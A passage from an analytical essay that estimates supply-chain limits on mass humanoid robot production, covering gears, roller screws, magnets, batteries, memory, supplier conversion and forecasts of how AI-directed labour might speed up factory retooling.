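Cameras, bearings and simple sensors would not run short. Each year the world makes 7 billion cameras, tens of billions of bearings, and 31 billion sensors in the category that includes motion-sensing chips. Building 100 million robots with eight cameras each would use about 11 percent of a year's cameras.

The ceilings are too high in one respect, because other buyers will still need these parts. The 570,000 robotic arms built each year have about six joints each, so they alone need some 3 million reducers. But the ceilings may also be too low, because public data on the less common parts are scarce and probably miss some production, and because some factories have spare capacity. Leaderdrive, China's largest maker of strain wave gears, could make 640,000 in 2025 but used only 68 percent of that capacity,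 according to a broker's note summarised by the Chinese finance site CFi.CN.

The strain wave figure looks the most doubtful. Denain and Rivière put world output at about 12 million a year. Another broker's note on CFi.CN gives the Japanese company Harmonic Drive a capacity of 3.47 million in 2026, and says Leaderdrive is adding 1 million and its rival Laifual will reach 800,000. With Leaderdrive's existing plant, the three companies' capacity comes to 5.9 million. Unless smaller companies make the rest of the 12 million, strain wave gears would also limit production to about 500,000 robots.

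Reducers do not appear to be scarce today. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, written in 2025, found that motors and gearboxes were cheap and "not in short supply". The 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint expects for 2026 would need 300,000 planetary reducers, a tenth of current output. But Lambert reports that some of Tesla's suppliers already can't maintain quality at volume, even though Tesla is building only several hundred robots a week.

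### How the reducers work

In a planetary gearbox, the motor turns a small "sun" gear at the centre. Three or more "planet" gears mesh with the sun and roll around the inside of a toothed ring, and the plate that holds them turns the joint. With 20 teeth on the sun and 80 on the ring, the motor turns five times for each turn of the joint. The planets share the load, so the gearbox can withstand the jolt of a footstep. But gears need a little clearance to turn, which leaves free play, called backlash. A second stage raises the reduction to 25 to 1 but adds backlash.

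In a cycloidal reducer, the motor turns an off-centre cam, which pushes a disc with a wavy edge around the inside of a ring of pins. The disc has one lobe fewer than the ring has pins, so each turn of the motor rotates the disc by one lobe. With 40 pins and 39 lobes, the reduction is 39 to 1. Many lobes press on pins at once, so the reducer can take heavy shocks, but an error in the disc's shape can make it vibrate or jam.

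In a strain wave gear, an oval plug turns inside a thin-walled steel cup and bends it, pushing the teeth on the cup's rim into a rigid ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, one turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth. This gives a reduction of 100 to 1 in a small, light unit with almost no backlash. The drawback is metal fatigue, because the cup flexes twice for every turn of the motor. At 2,000 turns a minute, it flexes 2.4 billion times in 10,000 hours, and a scratch or an impurity in the steel can grow into a crack.

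### How a roller screw works

A planetary roller screw turns rotation into a straight push. Several threaded rollers circle a central screw inside a nut, and when the motor turns the nut, the screw slides in or out. A ball screw does the same job with steel balls, but rollers touch the thread in many more places, so they carry more load in the same space. This suits a robot's knees and ankles, which may have to take several times the robot's weight when it lands.

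According to CFi.CN, each Optimus needs 14 roller screws, worth 7,000 to 28,000 yuan in total (roughly $1,000 to $4,000). The screws are inverted, with the long thread inside the nut instead of on the screw, which makes them more compact but harder to manufacture.

In *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, McKinsey rates roller screws a more acute risk than strain wave gears, because few companies make them, delivery times are long and there are few substitutes. Denain and Rivière's ceiling, however, is lower for strain wave gears than for roller screws. McKinsey also thinks cycloidal reducers are easier to scale than strain wave gears, although cycloidal reducers have the lower ceiling. The ceilings depend on how many of each part companies make now, whereas McKinsey also considers how easily they could make more.

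### Why output is slow to expand

Makers of gears and screws usually cut the teeth or thread in fairly soft steel, then harden it in a furnace. Hardening distorts the part, so they leave a little extra metal and grind it off afterwards. The finished surface has to be accurate to a few micrometres. A steel part 100 mm long grows by more than a micrometre for each degree it warms, so the workshop needs a steady temperature as well as good machines.

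Internal threads are the slowest to grind because the grinding wheel has to fit inside the nut, on a thin spindle that bends if the wheel presses too hard. According to CFi.CN's summary, high-end machines for this work are scarce, take a long time to arrive, and then need lengthy testing before a company can rely on them. McKinsey describes similar delays for strain wave gears, which need special tooling, precise measuring equipment and long qualification. For torque sensors, the bottleneck is calibration. The type that measures force in every direction needs very careful calibration, and suppliers have automated little of that work.

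A planetary reducer has at least five gears, so the 600 million reducers in 100 million robots would contain at least 3 billion. Grinding them all in a year would take more than 8,000 machines if each ran for 6,000 hours and finished one gear a minute, roughly the pace of a car-transmission line. At five minutes a gear, it would take about 42,000. Machine-tool companies probably build a few thousand gear grinders a year at most, so they would have to expand before the reducer makers could.

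### From half a million robots to 100 million

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under companies' present plans. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. That is still far below the 200-fold rise that 100 million robots would require.

A few more years of growth could close the gap. If the 10- to 30-fold rise took three years and output kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 200 times today's level after five to seven years. It would reach 2,000 times today's level, enough for a billion robots a year, after seven to ten. Output would have to grow 2.2- to 3.1-fold every year. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, but for less than seven years.

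Growth is much slower at present. China's market for strain wave gears should grow 26 percent, from 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 to 4.8 billion in 2026, according to industry estimates in Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). The number of gears sold may rise faster if prices fall. The broker's note on strain wave capacity forecasts that sales of the gears for robots will grow about 60 percent a year, or tenfold between 2025 and 2030. Brokers tend to be optimistic about companies whose shares they recommend, but the forecast suggests that a tenfold rise is not far-fetched.

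McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus. If 14 of them use roller screws, the other 14 presumably need rotary reducers. Tesla's Fremont plant would then need 14 million of each a year to build the planned million robots. If all the rotary joints used strain wave gears, the plant would need more of them than Denain and Rivière think the world now makes.

### What dexterous hands would add

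The reference robot behind these ceilings has fairly simple hands. Denain and Rivière warn that hands like Tesla's could triple the number of reducers, and they give the current Optimus roughly 50 actuators per hand. That figure seems to be for both hands together. McKinsey counts 50 in the two hands, and TeslaMagz, a fan site, says Tesla's patent application describes 25 per arm. The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors* describes a hand that can move in 22 independent ways, plus three more in the forearm, which fits 25 actuators per side.

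Optimus therefore has 78 actuators in all, instead of the 128 that 50 per hand would imply. The warning still holds, because 78 reducers would be three and a half times the reference robot's total of about 22. But the finger actuators may not all need precision reducers. The finance site Cnfol lists 12 miniature ball screws for a humanoid's hands, which probably describes a simpler hand than Tesla's latest.

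The hands would add to the shortage and also create a separate one. Tesla puts the motors in the forearm and runs three thin cables to each finger, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Optimus V3 hand and arm details revealed in new patents*. The gears for these motors are much smaller than those for a shoulder, so companies that make shoulder gears may not be able to supply them. Building 100 million robots a year to Tesla's design would take 5 billion of these tiny actuators annually. At an industry conference in August 2026, one supplier said that shrinking a motor to 8 or even 6 mm was a challenge for both materials and manufacturing, according to Science and Technology Daily (2026).

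Musk has estimated that the hand accounts for about 60 percent of the difficulty of Optimus. In October, Tesla moved its target for customer deliveries to late 2027 because of problems with the hands, durability and AI, according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

### Batteries and lithium

Batteries, magnets and memory chips come from much larger industries. The amounts per robot below and the figure for world memory output are rough assumptions.

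| Input | Amount per robot | World output a year | Share for 100 million robots | Share for a billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 2 kWh | 2 billion kWh | 10% | 100% |
| Rare-earth magnets | 2 kg | about 290,000 tonnes (capacity) | 70% | 700% |
| Working memory | 64–128 GB | about 40 billion GB | 16–32% | 160–320% |

A billion robots a year with 2 kWh battery packs would need around 240,000 tonnes of lithium, about one year's mining. The packs would hold 2 billion kWh in total, which is what the battery industry already makes in a year, and each kWh takes a little over 0.1 kg of lithium. Todd passed on a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production, which is about ten times too high for packs of this size.

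The suggestion would be right if each robot carried 20 kWh, but such a pack would weigh about 100 kg, more than the robot itself. Spare packs are a better reason to raise the estimate. A robot that used 500 watts would empty a 2 kWh pack in four hours, so it would need a second pack to work around the clock, unless it worked plugged in. Each robot would also go through some 2,000 charges a year, so its packs might last only two or three years. At a billion robots a year, lithium demand could then be two or three times current production, which would be a serious problem, but 100 million robots a year would not cause one.

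Manufacturers would need suitable battery packs as well as the right chemistry and enough cells. SemiAnalysis notes that robot packs come in many shapes and sizes and have stricter weight limits than car packs. It expects this lack of standardisation to be one of the largest battery problems as production grows.

### Magnets and export controls

Compact, powerful motors depend on permanent magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron. If each of the 28 motors in a robot's body contains 50 to 100 grams of magnet, and each motor in the hands contains a few grams, a robot needs about 1.5 to 3 kg. At 2 kg per robot, making 100 million robots a year would require 200,000 tonnes of magnets annually.

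SemiAnalysis has heard that China can make 250,000 to 275,000 tonnes of magnets a year, and puts China's share of the market at 90 percent, which implies a world capacity of around 290,000 tonnes. Making 100 million robots a year would take about 70 percent of that, though the true share could be well above or below this because the capacity figures are rumoured. Cars, wind turbines and air conditioners already use most of the supply. But SemiAnalysis expects Chinese capacity to double within five years, and converting car plants would free the magnets that would have gone into their cars. Magnets therefore look manageable at 100 million robots a year. A billion a year would need about seven times present capacity and enough mines to supply it.

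Politics could cause a shortage much sooner. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them. The list included dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. Musk said on Tesla's next earnings call that the controls were limiting Optimus production, according to Patsnap, a patent-data company. China announced much wider controls that October, then suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States, but kept the April licence requirements.

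The controls affect where companies can build robots more than how many the world can build, since a plant in China doesn't need an export licence. But they could be decisive for a Western car maker. According to McKinsey, China does about 69 percent of rare-earth mining and 90 percent of magnet processing. SemiAnalysis thinks it takes five to ten years to establish high-volume production elsewhere, which is longer than the entire lag the argument predicts.

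### Memory and onboard computers

Most humanoid makers buy ready-made AI computers, usually from Nvidia's Jetson series. The larger models have 64 or 128 GB of memory, while a typical phone has perhaps 8 GB. So far, the memory shortage of 2026 has raised the cost of robots more than it has limited their number. Even at 128 GB each, 50,000 humanoids would use less than a thousandth of the world's memory.

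Building 100 million robots a year would take 6 to 13 billion GB of memory, about as much as the world's phones used in 2025. Robot makers could probably outbid phone makers, because a $20,000 robot with 128 GB sells for about $160 per gigabyte of memory, while a $400 phone with 8 GB sells for $50 per gigabyte. Data centres are much harder to outbid. They are already buying so much memory that phone shipments are falling, and human-level AI would presumably increase their demand further. Robots could carry less memory if data centres did most of their computing, but the data centres would then need more.

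Processors raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. If a robot's main chip is four times the size of a phone's, 100 million robots would use as much silicon as 400 million phones. According to McKinsey, the main difficulty is making separate boards for vision, balance and joint control work together quickly and safely. Car makers can buy standard control units that meet safety rules, but robot makers have no equivalent. More engineering could solve this, so human-level AI should help with it more directly than with a shortage of gear grinders.

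### More reducers, or fewer per robot

Reducers are much easier to scale than advanced chips. Denain and Rivière point out that reducer makers work to micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies are also expanding quickly. Leaderdrive's new plant will raise the company's capacity about two and a half times, and the company plans to list shares in Hong Kong to fund itself, according to Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Liao (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* that planetary reducers have become a main source of growth for Taiwan's Apex Dynamics.

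Some manufacturers are trying to avoid slow machining. The German parts maker Schaeffler says it now stamps a reducer part that the rest of the industry machines, according to Science and Technology Daily. CFi.CN describes cold forming for roller screws, which presses the thread into the metal instead of cutting it. This is faster and wastes less steel, but it is less accurate, so companies still have to finish some surfaces afterwards. Researchers at Xiangtan University are studying how to cut hardened ball screws on a lathe instead of grinding them, Global Times reported in June 2026. If these methods work at scale, the number of grinding machines will limit production much less.

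Car-transmission plants could also make gears for robots. A conventional automatic transmission contains three or four planetary gear sets, so 30 million transmissions contain about 100 million sets, more than 30 times the current output of precision planetary reducers. As drivers switch to electric cars, these plants will have more spare capacity. Transmission gears are too large for most robot joints and have more backlash than precision reducers, but the plants already have the right kinds of grinders, furnaces and machinists for making robot gears.

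Designers can also use fewer scarce parts. Direct drive eliminates the reducer by having a large motor turn the joint itself, but that motor needs far more copper and magnet for the same force, which worsens the magnet shortage. Wheels and simple grippers would reduce the number of joints. Hands can also be made more cheaply. *CRAFT* (Lin, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand built from hard and soft plastic that can hold chopsticks in a laboratory, though years of factory work would be a much harder test.

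Removing the need for one scarce part often leaves output limited by another. If the reference robot had wheels and needed no planetary reducers, its four cycloidal reducers would still limit output to 500,000 a year. Replacing those with strain wave gears would increase the number of strain wave gears per robot from 12 to 16 and raise the limit to 750,000, only one and a half times the original figure. Using simple grippers would raise it little further, because the reference robot's hands are already not very dexterous.

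Accepting less precise gears could make a much larger difference. Many four-legged robots use planetary gearboxes with a low reduction, which are easier to make, and rely on software to control the force. Denain and Rivière put the price of an entry-level model at about $1,600. Such a robot usually has 12 leg joints, so each joint must cost less than $135, even if the rest of the robot were free. Cordless drills, which factories make by the million, also contain planetary gearboxes. A humanoid with joints like these would be less accurate, but it could use its cameras to correct the position of its hand, as people do with their eyes. If that is good enough for most factory work, the 500,000 ceiling applies only to robots for the most precise jobs.

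## Suppliers behind the assembly plant

Premise 4 also requires many companies to change what they make at roughly the same time. The reader whose comment Todd reproduces makes this the main objection to the argument from existing factories. Todd's estimate treats the factory as the limit on output, and the reader replies that this is "very rarely so". Large plants usually stop because a part is missing, whether from a storm, an outbreak of illness or a shortage of components such as memory chips. The biggest plants depend on whole regions of tier 2, tier 3 and tier 4 suppliers, such as the one around Wolfsburg, Volkswagen's home town. A converted assembly plant would be of little use if those suppliers kept making car parts.

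The first half of the objection is clearly right. In 2021 a chip shortage kept car makers from building millions of cars, though many of the missing chips cost only a dollar or two. The regions are also as large as the reader suggests. Wuhu, the Chinese city where the car maker Chery is based, has 3,000 to 4,000 parts suppliers in three tiers, according to a Chery executive cited in *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

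Most of those suppliers would not have to change much, though. The same executive, Zhang Guibing, thinks about 70 percent of the car industry's capabilities carry over to robots. An analyst quoted in Gasgoo's *Foreign Tier 1 Suppliers Begin "Selling Scenarios" to Robotics Companies* (2026) puts the overlap between the two supply chains at 60 to 70 percent. Both figures look like rules of thumb rather than measurements. A robot needs all of its parts, so how long a conversion takes depends on the parts that don't carry over. Many of these are in the joints. McKinsey estimates that actuators, which drive the joints, make up 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Electric cars use similar motors and power electronics, but not similar precision gears or force sensors.

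### One joint, tier by tier

Making a single robot joint takes more than 40 kinds of material and 20 to 30 companies, not counting its chips, according to Gasgoo's *AI Needs a Body, and Beijing Uses Its Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). For an elbow with a strain wave gear, converting factories would go smoothly for some parts and stall on others.

Tier 1 suppliers assemble the actuator, or joint, from parts and test it. This work can grow quickly. EYOU, a Shanghai company, sold 95,000 joints in 2025 and told Tao and Zhang that it expected to ship more than a million in 2026. At 28 joints per robot, a million would be enough for about 36,000 humanoids. That is roughly a third of the 100,000 or more that China's industry ministry expects for 2026, according to Gasgoo. Counterpoint's worldwide forecast is only about half as high. A company in Wuxi that forges car parts makes EYOU's housings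 to the same specifications. Tier 2 car suppliers also routinely make wiring and circuit boards.

Tier 2 suppliers make the reducer, such as a strain wave gear. A typical car supplier has lathes and furnaces, but the gear's flexible steel cup needs a surface roughness of no more than 0.1 micrometres. Ordinary machine tools can hardly achieve this, according to *Domestic Production Rate Exceeds 60%*, an article from the trade-fair organiser ITES China.

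**Tier 3, the bearings.** The reducer contains a thin bearing that bends with the oval plug, and usually another with crossed rollers that holds the joint rigid. The world makes tens of billions of bearings a year, but most are simpler than these. Gasgoo's *Zhenhua Bearing's Robot Joint Bearings Enter Volume Supply* (2026) reports that Zhenhua, a Shanghai company whose products include tensioner bearings, began supplying reducer bearings in volume in 2026. They meet the P4 precision class, which allows errors of only a few micrometres. To reach that precision, Zhenhua had to work on its designs, the grinding of the tracks the rollers run in, assembly, and life testing. It makes 84 million sets of bearings a year but has not said how many are for robots.

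**Tier 4** is the steel. Bearing steel has to be very clean, but quantity should not be a problem. If each robot contained 5 kg of it, 100 million robots would need 500,000 tonnes, and Chinese mills already make several million tonnes a year.

A conversion is most likely to stall outside this chain, at the companies that build grinding machines for tiers 2 and 3. An ordinary car-parts shop could cut a part from soft steel and harden it, but the steps after hardening need much better equipment. For the nut of a roller screw, *High-precision Machining of Internal Threads in Nuts and Shafts*, a page by the German machine-tool maker EMAG, lists these steps as hard turning, grinding and fine boring, and the machines have to hold the thread to within a micrometre.

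Those machines also contain precision bearings, ball screws and linear guides, so their builders would compete with robot makers for some of the same scarce parts. This need not cause a long delay if the machine builders get their parts first. A grinder that finished three precision screws a day could supply about 900 a year, enough for 300 new grinders with three screws each. The delay would be worst at the start, when there were few machines and robot makers had already bought up their output.

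Each tier of suppliers also adds time, because each company has to qualify the parts it buys. A reducer maker can't finish its endurance tests until the bearing design is final, and an actuator maker can't finish its tests until the reducer is final. If each round takes three to six months, three rounds in a row take 9 to 18 months. Companies can overlap the rounds by testing with provisional parts, but they have to start again if a part changes.

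Skipping the tests would be risky because a humanoid has many joints that can fail. According to Gasgoo, the city of Beijing's plan for 2026 to 2028 calls for robots that average more than 2,000 hours between failures. If a robot had 28 joints and they caused all its failures, each joint would have to average 56,000 hours between failures, or more than six years of continuous running.

### Skill that nobody has written down

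Running new machines well takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but have not written down, and often could not fully describe. For example, a grinder operator may hear that a wheel is getting dull before the parts go out of tolerance, or know how much a certain steel warps in a certain furnace.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks know-how that isn't in textbooks could hold AI back for a long time. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR, he imagined that everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from causing a defect.

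Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is so profitable. She also said that AI might become very good at learning unfamiliar jobs by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving by trial and error.

The first reply works better for chips than for gears, because a chip plant earns enough to justify training an AI on all its quirks, while a bearing workshop with 200 employees probably doesn't. The interviewer, Clara Collier, made a similar point about upstream components in general. Cotra answered that broadly trained robots would learn those jobs too, as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. The incentive would also grow in a robot boom, since whichever part was holding up production would become very valuable.

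Trial and error is much easier with gears than with chips. A wafer takes around three months to pass through a chip plant, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait that long to see the result. A gear maker can grind a gear, measure it and adjust the machine within hours, which allows hundreds of trials in the same three months. Gears also need only micrometre accuracy, while chips need nanometre accuracy. Durability is slower to test, because if a change makes gears wear out early, the wear may not show up for months.

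A conversion would also be easier than Lee's scenario, because the experts would still be there to teach newcomers. Reducer output would have to grow 2.2- to 3.1-fold a year to supply 100 million robots within five to seven years. At that pace, each experienced worker would have to train one or two newcomers a year, which is demanding but plausible. A bigger obstacle is that most of the experts work for a few companies that don't want to train competitors.

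Knowledge of how to make precision gears has taken a decade or more to spread when nobody was in a particular hurry. Japan's Nabtesco made its first cycloidal gear in 1980 and still supplies nearly 60 percent of gearboxes for medium and large industrial robots, according to SemiAnalysis, partly because almost every order is customised. China's Leaderdrive, founded in 2003, took 14 years to make its first 100,000 strain wave gears. SemiAnalysis also says Leaderdrive had captured 90 percent of the Chinese market by then. That seems too high, because an AI-generated timeline published by Caixin Global (2025) puts Japanese companies' share of that market at 42.9 percent in 2021 and 41.6 percent in early 2024. The 90 percent may be Leaderdrive's share among Chinese manufacturers only.

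Chinese companies caught up faster in the main type of cycloidal reducer, where the Japanese share of the Chinese market fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 44 percent by the end of 2023. This history makes the reader's figure of 20 years from laboratory to factory seem too long for gears, since much of the delay came from weak demand rather than the difficulty of learning. It also gives little reason to expect a transfer within months, unless AI learns far faster than Leaderdrive's engineers did.

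### Car suppliers that have moved into robots

Schaeffler, the German maker of bearings and car parts, has gone further than most suppliers. On 20 October 2026 it opened a robot-parts factory of about 7,500 square metres in Taicang, near Shanghai, where six humanoids help assemble joints. *Schaeffler opens Taicang factory integrating humanoid robot production and training* (Monika, 2026) puts the company's total humanoid orders so far at €400 million. If the joints for one robot cost between $12,000 and $90,000, as McKinsey's ranges imply, those orders would cover very roughly 5,000 to 40,000 robots.

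The orders are large for the humanoid industry but small for Schaeffler, whose third-quarter sales were €5.8 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Schaeffler* (2026). McKinsey describes a large car supplier, almost certainly Schaeffler, that had no humanoid business and became a key actuator supplier in under two years. That is encouraging for premise 4, but Schaeffler already made precision bearings and screws, and a company that stamps brackets or moulds dashboards would have much more to learn.

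Other suppliers are at an earlier stage. Bosch has agreed to supply components to the German robot maker Neura, and the Canadian supplier Magna has bought a stake in the humanoid maker Sanctuary AI. Hyundai Mobis, Hyundai's parts company, is to supply actuators for Boston Dynamics' Atlas. The engine and transmission division of the Chinese car maker GAC agreed in June 2026 to work with Huilun Tech on assembling humanoids and making joint modules, according to Gasgoo's *Huilun Tech and GAC Powertrain BU Partner to Advance Mass Production* (2026). If the work goes ahead, it could show whether transmission plants can make robot joints.

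A Goldman Sachs survey of nine Chinese suppliers seems to show much more capacity. Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs surveyed Sanhua and other 'Chinese robotics supply chains'* describes a "capacity-first" strategy, with companies preparing to supply 100,000 to 1 million robots a year. The numbers come from a 7 November 2025 note by the analyst Jacqueline Du, who spoke to the companies that week. *Humanoid Robot Roundup* (2025) reproduces the note's main points and lists the nine as Sanhua, Tuopu, Rongtai, Shuanghuan, Minth, Joyson, Zhaowei, Best Precision and Shuanglin. All have some connection to the car industry.

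Du's note is more cautious than the headlines. The capacity was still only planned, and most of the companies meant to add it gradually as orders came in. None had confirmed a sizable order or a production date. The figures also count "robot equivalent" units, which presumably means enough of one company's parts for one robot. Minth makes parts for robot heads, for instance, so its capacity can't be added to that of a gear maker. Goldman itself forecast global shipments of only 1.38 million humanoids in 2035.

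Rumoured orders are easily mistaken for real ones, as happened in October 2025 with Sanhua, which is best known for parts that heat and cool cars and buildings. Its Shenzhen shares rose 10 percent in a day as reports spread that Tesla had ordered at least 180,000 linear actuators from it for 5 billion yuan. Sanhua denied the order that night, according to City News Service's *Sanhua Denies US$685 Million Optimus Order* (2025), but *Humanoid Robot Roundup* repeated the story three weeks later. At 14 actuators per robot, 180,000 would have supplied only about 13,000 robots. Sanhua has more than 180 robotics engineers and plans plants in Hangzhou and Mexico, but it had not disclosed its capacity, according to Chen and Yin in *Sanhua's Tesla order rumor fuels China's robot frenzy, tests industrial reality*.

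McKinsey explains that suppliers won't build dedicated lines until robot makers can promise steady orders for several years, which robot makers can't do while robots are expensive and designs keep changing. Human-level AI could break this deadlock by making robots useful enough to sell in huge numbers. Today's lack of orders is therefore weak evidence about how fast suppliers could expand in a boom, but it does mean that most of the expansion would start only when the boom did.

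### China and the West

A conversion would have to build more of the supply chain in some countries than in others. SemiAnalysis estimates that a robot arm modelled on the UR5e, a common lightweight arm, costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. Morgan Stanley found a smaller gap in selling prices, with Chinese robots at least 20 percent cheaper than foreign models on average, according to Fortune (2026). The gap is probably smaller partly because many foreign robots contain Chinese parts. SemiAnalysis notes that even components labelled "Made in USA" rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials.

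Suppliers' speed may matter more than their cost. The founder of EngineAI, a robot maker in Shenzhen, told Tao and Zhang that the company can get about 80 percent of its core components within 10 kilometres. Under Beijing's plan, shared workshops for machining, heat treatment, circuit boards and wiring are meant to deliver a new sample one or two days after a design change. Ten rounds of changes to a part would take about three weeks at two days a round, but about seven months at three weeks a round.

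SemiAnalysis blames this kind of delay for the failure of GoPro's Karma drone in 2016. GoPro designed in California and manufactured mostly in Asia, so each new version took several weeks. Its Chinese rival DJI could get parts from Shenzhen factories within hours. The Karma had a shorter battery life and a fault that sometimes cut its power in flight. AI could speed up the design work between versions, but a company like GoPro would still have to wait for parts to cross the Pacific.

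China is not self-sufficient either. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report by a German institute that studies China, says Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90 percent of the special ball screws used for precise positioning in robots. It also cites a Chinese ranking of key robot components that gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B and the United States a C. According to the newsletter The Body Problem, a US government commission found in November 2025 that China imported about 70 percent of its precision actuators and 90 percent of its ball screws. But EYOU told Tao and Zhang that joint makers around Shanghai could buy practically everything from Chinese companies. Both claims may be true if the imports are mainly for more demanding machines than today's humanoids.

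A conversion confined to China could therefore begin almost at once, with somewhat less precise joints, and would mainly have difficulty getting the best screws and grinding machines. The United States on its own would have to build or greatly enlarge nearly every tier below final assembly. It could get gears, screws and machine tools from Japan and Europe but would still need magnets and battery cells, and Chinese companies make about 80 percent of the world's cells. Retooling a plant takes six to ten months, which would be a small part of the delay for an American car maker cut off from China.

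## How far AI direction could shorten a conversion

Premise 5 is that AI would shorten any remaining delay in retooling plants and expanding the supply of parts. At first there would be few useful robots, so AI would have to work mostly through people.

### Shulman's mechanism

In the interview with Patel, Shulman describes how AI could use human hands to build the first large wave of robots:

1. AI designs the robots and the process for making them.
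2. AI plans and manages the conversion, down to each part of the process.
3. People who lose office jobs to AI, and others who now earn very little, move into factory and construction work.
4. An AI watches through each worker's phone or headset and explains what to do, step by step.
5. Robots take over the physical work once there are enough of them.

The fourth step is AI-directed labour. In an example Kokotajlo gave in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a worker who knows nothing about construction holds up a phone, and a superintelligence tells them where each part goes and which way round.

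Shulman supposes that hand motions make up about 10 percent of the work people do now. If so, a rich country could increase its manual labor tenfold by moving people from thinking work to manual work. Shulman also thinks that coaching could make workers in poor countries five or ten times as productive, but notes that this estimate leaves out the time needed to build tools for them.

An overall shortage of workers is unlikely to delay a conversion. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need at most 120,000 staff. Skilled workers, such as the electricians and technicians who install production lines, would be much harder to find. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, the forum version of Todd's essay, describes flights to Monterrey in Mexico on which about 80 percent of the passengers seem to be technicians, many on their way to service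 equipment in the city's new factories. If an AI could guide a local worker through the same repair, the factory would not have to wait for a technician to fly in.

### How much factory work is looking and deciding

Shulman also claims that even in an advanced factory, workers spend most of their time looking at things or deciding what to change, and little of it moving their hands. He gives no data for this, and it probably holds for only some jobs.

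AI direction would raise workers' output least on assembly lines. On a line that finishes a car a minute, engineers already divide up the tasks so that each worker is busy for most of that minute. AI could help a new assembler learn the job, but phone factories already train people for simple assembly in a few days.

The claim fits maintenance much better. Managers measure the share of a technician's day spent on hands-on work, which they call "wrench time", and often quote figures of 25 to 35 percent. Technicians spend only part of the remaining time thinking. They also walk to the machine, look for tools and wait for parts or for permission to start. If hands-on work takes 30 percent of the time and AI eliminates half of everything else, the job takes 65 percent as long, which makes it about 1.5 times as fast.

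### The claimed speed-ups

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up robot production disagree widely about how much.

| Forecast | Robots a year | When |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, without help from AI | 1 billion | perhaps under 5 years |
| Todd, with superintelligence | 1 billion | 6 months to 2½ years, if the speed-up applies to the whole conversion |
| Kokotajlo's comment | 1 billion | about a year after superintelligence |
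| *AI 2027* | 12 million | about a year after superintelligence |
| Binder | tens of millions | within a few years of human-level AI |

Todd guesses that a scale-up assisted by superintelligence could go 2 to 10 times faster than any in history. His reasons are that AI would help manage factory construction and that the first robots could work on new factories around the clock. The second reason applies mainly to constructing new factories after a conversion.

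Kokotajlo's January 2025 comment on Todd's essay makes the strongest claim. He imagines giving a superintelligence two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics. Within a week it produces a plan for refitting existing factories to make a million robots a year, and carrying it out takes six months. Production would then be a hundred times the 10,000 robots a year he starts from. At the same pace, output would reach a billion a year after 15 months, so his overall guess of about a year requires growth to speed up.

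*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which came out three months later, describes a scenario in which robot production grows far more slowly. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The United States and China set up special economic zones where they waive most rules, and high pay attracts people who have lost their jobs. AI directs these workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That is about one-eightieth of the figure in Kokotajlo's comment, after the same length of time.

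Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's writers, explained the estimate in an interview with Patel in April 2025. The fastest conversion the team could find was the wartime switch from cars to bombers, which took about three years from the decision to a rate of one bomber an hour. Alexander called that effort "a comedy of errors" and thought superintelligence could do it three times as fast, in about a year. But Ford built Willow Run, the plant that reached that rate, from scratch. Converted engine plants are a better precedent, and they took about 23 months on average. A third of that is about eight months, which is slightly faster than the forecast.

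Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team had guessed a speed-up of about five times, not three. He argued that the best industrial managers are much faster than good ones, which suggests that nobody is close to a limit. He reasoned that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. In a comment on Todd's essay, he made a similar argument about SpaceX, which seemed to be moving about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin.

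This is reasonable evidence that good management can speed up physical projects as well as paperwork, because both companies had to build and test real rockets. It is weaker evidence for the size of the speedup, because Blue Origin chose a gradual approach for much of its history and, as Patel pointed out, SpaceX still needed two decades of experiments.

Tesla's Fremont plant is a more direct comparison because it shows Musk's pace on a humanoid. Musk expects large-scale production there 20 to 23 months after he announced the conversion. At twice that speed, it would take 10 to 12 months, which matches the year in *AI 2027*. However, Fremont is designed to make a million robots a year, so reaching the scenario's output would take the equivalent of twelve such lines at once, and reaching the output in Kokotajlo's comment would take a thousand.

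None of these figures comes from a model of a factory. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) models the whole American economy, using government tables of what each industry buys from the others. It assumes AI that can do human thinking work, with no superintelligence and no new technology. In the model, robot output rises from near zero to tens of millions a year within a few years. The rise takes that long partly because the machine tools needed to make robots are scarce at the start.

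Lee expects much slower progress. In the conversation with Cotra, he guessed that going from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. He based this on driverless taxis and on sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. Production of general-purpose robots would probably grow faster than these examples suggest, because neither business had a superintelligence managing it or profits as large as such robots might bring.

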